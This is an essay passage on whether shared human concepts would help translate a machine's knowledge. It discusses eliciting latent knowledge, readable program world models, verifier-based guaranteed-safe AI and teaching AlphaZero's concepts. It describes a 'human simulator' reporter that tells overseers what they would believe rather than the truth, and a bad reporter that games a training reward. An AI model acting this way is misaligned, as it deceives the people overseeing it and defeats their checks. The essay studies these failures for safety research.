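| Domain | Are the concepts like programs? | Can a machine have the same primitives and prior? | Does it find the same programs? | Do people share the concepts? | Does the match survive better prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules and number lists | Probably | Approximately | Often the same answers, but possibly with different parts | Often, though some people settle on simpler rules | Yes, if people can find the exact rule |
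| Handwritten characters | Plausibly | Partly, as the best-known model lacks symmetry and parallel lines | Often similar strokes | Not tested directly | Unknown |
| Falling and colliding objects | Disputed | Partly, in simulators written by hand | Mostly untested | Average judgements are consistent, but individual concepts are untested | Not for judgements or object shapes, though objects and forces may remain |
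| Everyday categories such as animals | Doubtful | No agreed list of primitives | Untested | The core, but not the details | Untested |

Explicit rules about simple objects are the only case in which all five premises nearly hold. Even there, the evidence comes mostly from adults in short experiments, and it supports the claim that such machines and people would give the same answers better than the claim that they would build their concepts from the same parts.

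A weaker version of the argument is more plausible for physical objects. A machine with a simulator could divide the world into objects, masses and forces, as people do, without sharing their crude representations of shape or their mistakes. But it would get this division mainly from the simulator's designers, and no experiment described here shows a machine arriving at it just by searching for short programs.

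For everyday categories and social life, the argument has hardly any direct support.

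## Whether shared concepts would make machine knowledge easier to translate

Even if a machine shared human concepts, someone would still have to find them inside it. The agents that learned human preferences from task descriptions, for example, kept their knowledge in network weights, where nobody can read it. Knowledge can also be readable without being based on human concepts, since a program in plain Python can use categories that no person has ever thought of.

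### Two ways to answer a question

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the translation problem with the AI that guards a diamond. It contains a *predictor*, which takes the camera's footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted videos look good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would pass, because the video would look the same. Yet the predictor probably represents the swap somewhere in its calculations, since the swap explains why the camera will still show a diamond.

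To get at this information, they would add a *reporter*, a second component that answers questions in ordinary language using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train the reporter only on situations they understand well enough to know the right answers. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever corresponds to the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is.
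- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and reports that.

The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If people give some wrong answers during training, training will even favor the human simulator, because the simulator copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a case where it fails. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault and labels the videos, because that person knows about any tampering. But a reporter could pass this training by reasoning in human concepts more thoroughly than any observer, and it would still miss tampering that depends on something no person understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but ordinary network training might reach the same knowledge with much less computation than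 any inquiry people can follow.

A more radical proposal is to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the best model lacks the concepts "diamond" and "robber", and people who adopted it could no longer answer questions about either. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this ontology mismatch hopeless, because people could study the model directly. They compare it to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it, along with software that displays the results as video. Discovering the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to everyday objects might take only a few, because the right match could be obvious once someone found it.

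However, they could not say how people would recognise the right match in every model they might receive. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an ARC follow-up on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), also assumes that a correct mapping exists but says ARC does not know how to carry it out.

### What matching concepts would change

One way to favor the direct translator is to penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the machine's terms. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator stays the same size, while these definitions grow as the machine's model moves further from human concepts, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields.

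As an invented example, a human simulator might take 10,000 bits. A direct translator might take 1,000 bits if the machine already represents solid objects, plus 2,500 for each layer between its model and those objects. The direct translator would then take 8,500 bits with three layers and 11,000 with four, so the penalty would favor the human simulator once there are four or more layers.

This suggests that shared concepts would help by keeping the direct translator short. The point about layers comes from Christiano and colleagues, but applying it to program learners is an inference. The benefit is also uncertain, because a machine that shared human concepts might well have a concept of belief. A reporter could then look up what the guard believes as easily as where the diamond is, so the human simulator would become short too.

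Other ways of training the reporter have their own loopholes. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video.

If people can read the machine's model, they may not need to train a reporter. Few works connect this possibility with research on how people learn concepts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* comes closest, since the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum co-wrote it and it recommends probabilistic programs as world models. None of the studies described here tests whether people get more truthful answers from a readable program than from a trained reporter, so the argument depends on worked examples.

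### One stack of boxes in two models

Three boxes stand on a shelf. The top one has a label that gives its weight as 4 kg, but it really weighs 12 kg. Two machines have both worked this out from a slight bend in the shelf that few people would notice. The first machine uses a physics engine with a mass variable for each box:

```
bottom = Box(mass=2)
middle = Box(mass=9)
top    = Box(mass=12, label=4)
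```

A person can read from this model that the top box weighs 12 kg, that its label is wrong, and that the bottom box supports 9 + 12 = 21 kg. The person can also delete the middle box's line and run the engine to find out what would happen without that box.

The second machine stores the same information as the four unlabelled numbers 11, 21, 14 and 4. The first three are the combined masses of the bottom and middle boxes, the middle and top boxes, and the bottom and top boxes. The fourth is the number on the label. The machine can predict everything the engine can, because the three sums determine all three masses. But its user sees only the four numbers and has to learn a rule for calculating the mass of the top box from them.

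The user therefore collects three other stacks with accurate labels and looks for a rule that gives the right weight each time. The table shows two rules that work.

| Stack | True masses, bottom to top | Machine's numbers | Rule 1: (second + third − first) / 2 | Rule 2: fourth number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2, 9, 4 | 11, 13, 6, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training | 5, 3, 1 | 8, 4, 6, 1 | 1 | 1 |
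| Training | 6, 2, 7 | 8, 9, 13, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| New stack with the wrong label | 2, 9, 12 | 11, 21, 14, 4 | 12 | 4 |

Rule 1 is a toy direct translator. Rule 2 is a toy human simulator, because a person who looked at the stack would believe the label. Both get every training example right, and rule 2 is simpler, so a preference for short rules would select the wrong one. More stacks with accurate labels would not help distinguish the rules. A single mislabelled box that somebody had weighed would distinguish them, but people can't supply such examples when they don't know that something has fooled them.

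Imagining changes is also harder with the second machine. The user would also have to learn that removing the middle box means changing the first number from 11 to 2 and the second from 21 to 12 while leaving the others alone. A real network may have thousands of such numbers and combine them in more complicated ways.

The engine is easier to query because its designers chose to represent the scene as boxes and masses before it received any input. Writing a model as code would not be enough to make it easier to query, since someone could write the second machine as a short program that stores the same four numbers.

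### Names that no longer fit

The engine would make the same predictions if its "mass" variable were called "q17". The name only describes what the variable is supposed to represent, and learning can change the variable so that the description is no longer true.

For example, suppose the engine assumes that every box has a friction coefficient of 0.4 and learns masses by watching people push boxes. The force needed to slide a box is proportional to its friction coefficient times its mass. A 5 kg box whose sticky base gives it a coefficient of 1.2 needs as much force as an ordinary 15 kg box, since 1.2 × 5 = 0.4 × 15. The engine can adjust only the mass, so it stores 15 kg. It will predict pushes correctly, but anyone who reads the variable to find out whether they can lift the box will think it is three times as heavy as it is.

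*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questions the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Programs should not be assumed to be interpretable either, but in this case the engine's code helps the reader choose a test. It shows that the same variable controls both sliding and lifting, so weighing a few boxes would be a good test. The unlabelled numbers do not suggest any particular test.

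### Categories without a word

A program learner may also need categories that people have never named. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a way to keep such categories understandable, which is to build a powerful world model that people can read, without attaching it to an agent that pursues goals. People could then search the model for knowledge such as how to make advanced AI safe. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

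The method would compress a large, varied dataset into the shortest possible description written in a language that people already understand, such as Python. If unfamiliar concepts describe the world best, the compressor has to define them in Python before using them. Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to form a chain of simple steps, because an enormous table of unexplained numbers would take too many bits. A reader could trace any term back to familiar ones, then work forward again.

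The boxes offer a small example:

```
k7(box)   if the box's centre of mass moves when the box tilts
k8(stack) if k7(top box) and not k7(any box below it)
```

A reader can quickly see that k7 means a box with loose contents. No everyday word exists for k8, but its definition is clear, and someone who uses it for a while might find it natural. A definition that depends on 50 earlier ones would be much harder to grasp, even if each step were simple.

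The main doubt is whether the shortest description would be this orderly. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that a maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Ruthenis expects some of the code to be terse and unclear, but hopes that practical adjustments can deal with it. Reusing parts does shorten a description, and it helps readers too. Experts could make sense of the library DreamCoder built to save space, but that library was small, so their success is little evidence about a model of the whole world.

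Ruthenis also argues that human minds prove such models are possible, since people can inspect and reason with their own concepts. This is only partly true, because the people who learned different rules in the "wudsy" game but described them all as "tallest" could not fully report even a simple concept. Ruthenis accepts that people can't break all their concepts down into basic operations, and would be satisfied if people understood a machine's model as well as their own.

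Several readers objected to other parts of the agenda. Steven Byrnes argued that a good world model needs an agent behind it, because there are endless facts to discover, even about the wrinkles in shirts, and only something with goals can decide which ones matter. Ruthenis replied that people could make this choice by selecting the data. A program induction researcher thought the plan would require a major revolution in the field and could not see its advantage over existing work. Ruthenis answered that the advantage would come from different mathematical tools, but did not want to describe it in public. Until there is a working method, the agenda is better treated as an argument that readable world models could exist than as a way to build them.

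### Programs too long to audit

The world is complicated, so an accurate model of it will be long. Wyeth cites Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Ruthenis replies that a long text can still be well organised. People can easily find the article they want on Wikipedia, even though nobody can hold all of it in mind.

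This reply is fair, because the theorem limits how short a predictor can be, not how clearly someone can arrange it. But answering a safety question often takes more than finding the relevant part of the program. Suppose the program has a million lines and an auditor can check 500 a day. If the diamond's location depends on 200 lines, checking them takes less than half a day, but if it depends on 100,000, the work takes 200 days, and the machine may have revised its program by then.

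Even a short program can be hard to translate. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor based on low-level physics, in which a few laws govern a vast number of atoms. A reader could understand every law and still not know where the diamond is. Readability therefore depends much less on a program's length than on whether its parts correspond to what people want to ask about.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how much safety they could provide. The levels that matter most here are these:

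| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test against models from science |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |

Language models that write probabilistic programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the results. According to the paper, accuracy will probably be one of the main difficulties. The paper also makes a good case for reading a machine's world model instead of its strategy for acting. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

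People are especially hard to model, and the paper acknowledges that there may be a fundamental trade-off between a readable model of human behaviour and an accurate one. It proposes listing what a person might do without predicting which action they will take. For example, a robot's world model could include the possibilities that a nearby worker steps left, steps right or stands still, and the robot would need a plan that is safe in all three cases. Such a model is easy to read, but requiring a plan to be safe in every case can rule out many useful plans.

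### Facts beyond human theories

Some of a machine's knowledge might not fit any human theory. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the vault's AI discovers how to corrupt a computer's memory through a property of transistors that physicists don't know about. People couldn't ask about this property because they lack the concepts to describe it.

People can still ask whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions like this one, about concrete things with clear answers, and think that solving it for such questions may be enough to use AI safely. A program could then describe the transistors in unfamiliar terms, as long as people could read the diamond's location from one of its variables. Shared concepts would need to cover the outcomes people care about, but not every mechanism that produces them.

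Limiting a machine to only human concepts could therefore be dangerous. A program that couldn't represent the attack would predict that the diamond was safe and give its owner a clear but false answer. Designers could instead fix a small set of human concepts, such as objects and locations, and let the learner add others. But if the learner made its best predictions using the new concepts, it could stop updating the old ones, and the location variable would become another whose name no longer described what it represented.

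### A stronger model beside the readable one

A readable world model is also less useful if a more capable, unreadable system makes the decisions. This concern is already realistic, because the newest language models do almost perfectly on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without a readable program, and at a much lower cost. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds little to the cost of an ordinary system, because developers will be tempted to skip an expensive one.

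*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a design in which people don't need to understand how the AI chooses its actions. A *verifier* checks the AI or its proposed actions against the world model and a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Suppose the AI proposes to put a fourth box on the stack. The verifier would use the physics engine to prove that the shelf will hold, or to calculate an upper bound on the probability that it won't.

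The guarantee is only as good as the world model. The paper gives a simple bound for a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of finishing without an error is at least 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The paper therefore recommends monitoring the running system for signs that its world model is wrong and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over.

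These measures help less when the AI knows something that the world model leaves out. An AI that understood the transistor attack could propose actions that the verifier would approve, because the readable model doesn't connect those actions with the diamond. To discover this, people would again need a reporter for the unreadable system. The readable model could supply many correct answers for training that reporter, but only about facts it contains. The direct translator and the human simulator may well agree on those facts, so the training might not separate them. Neither paper discusses this combination, but the difficulty follows from how Christiano and colleagues set up the problem.

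### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Researchers can also try to teach people a machine's concepts instead of giving machines human ones. The best-known attempt is Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and stores what it learned in a neural network. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity and searched for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected.

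They then kept only the concepts they judged teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero became better at finding the right moves after training on positions that illustrated it. It counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

In the final stage, four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style.

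The players learned from examples, without names or definitions, so they may have acquired AlphaZero's concepts or different ones that suggest the same moves. Similarly, two learners can agree about every magnet while grouping the metals differently. The difference hardly matters for winning at chess, but it would matter for the vault, where a person who had learned a slightly different concept of tampering could classify every example as the machine does and then miss a real theft.

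A program could make the teaching easier by providing a definition as well as examples. Someone learning k7 could read the rule, predict which boxes it covers and check the predictions. This combination seems promising, but none of the studies described here tested it with concepts people lacked.

Chess players can also test a strange move by playing on and seeing who wins, but many other subjects have no comparable test. Training machines to explain what they know may be expensive too. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a machine able to explain why a protein folds as it does could cost far more to train than one that only predicts the shape. If so, people would keep learning some of what machines know, but the gap between what machines can predict and what they can explain would grow.
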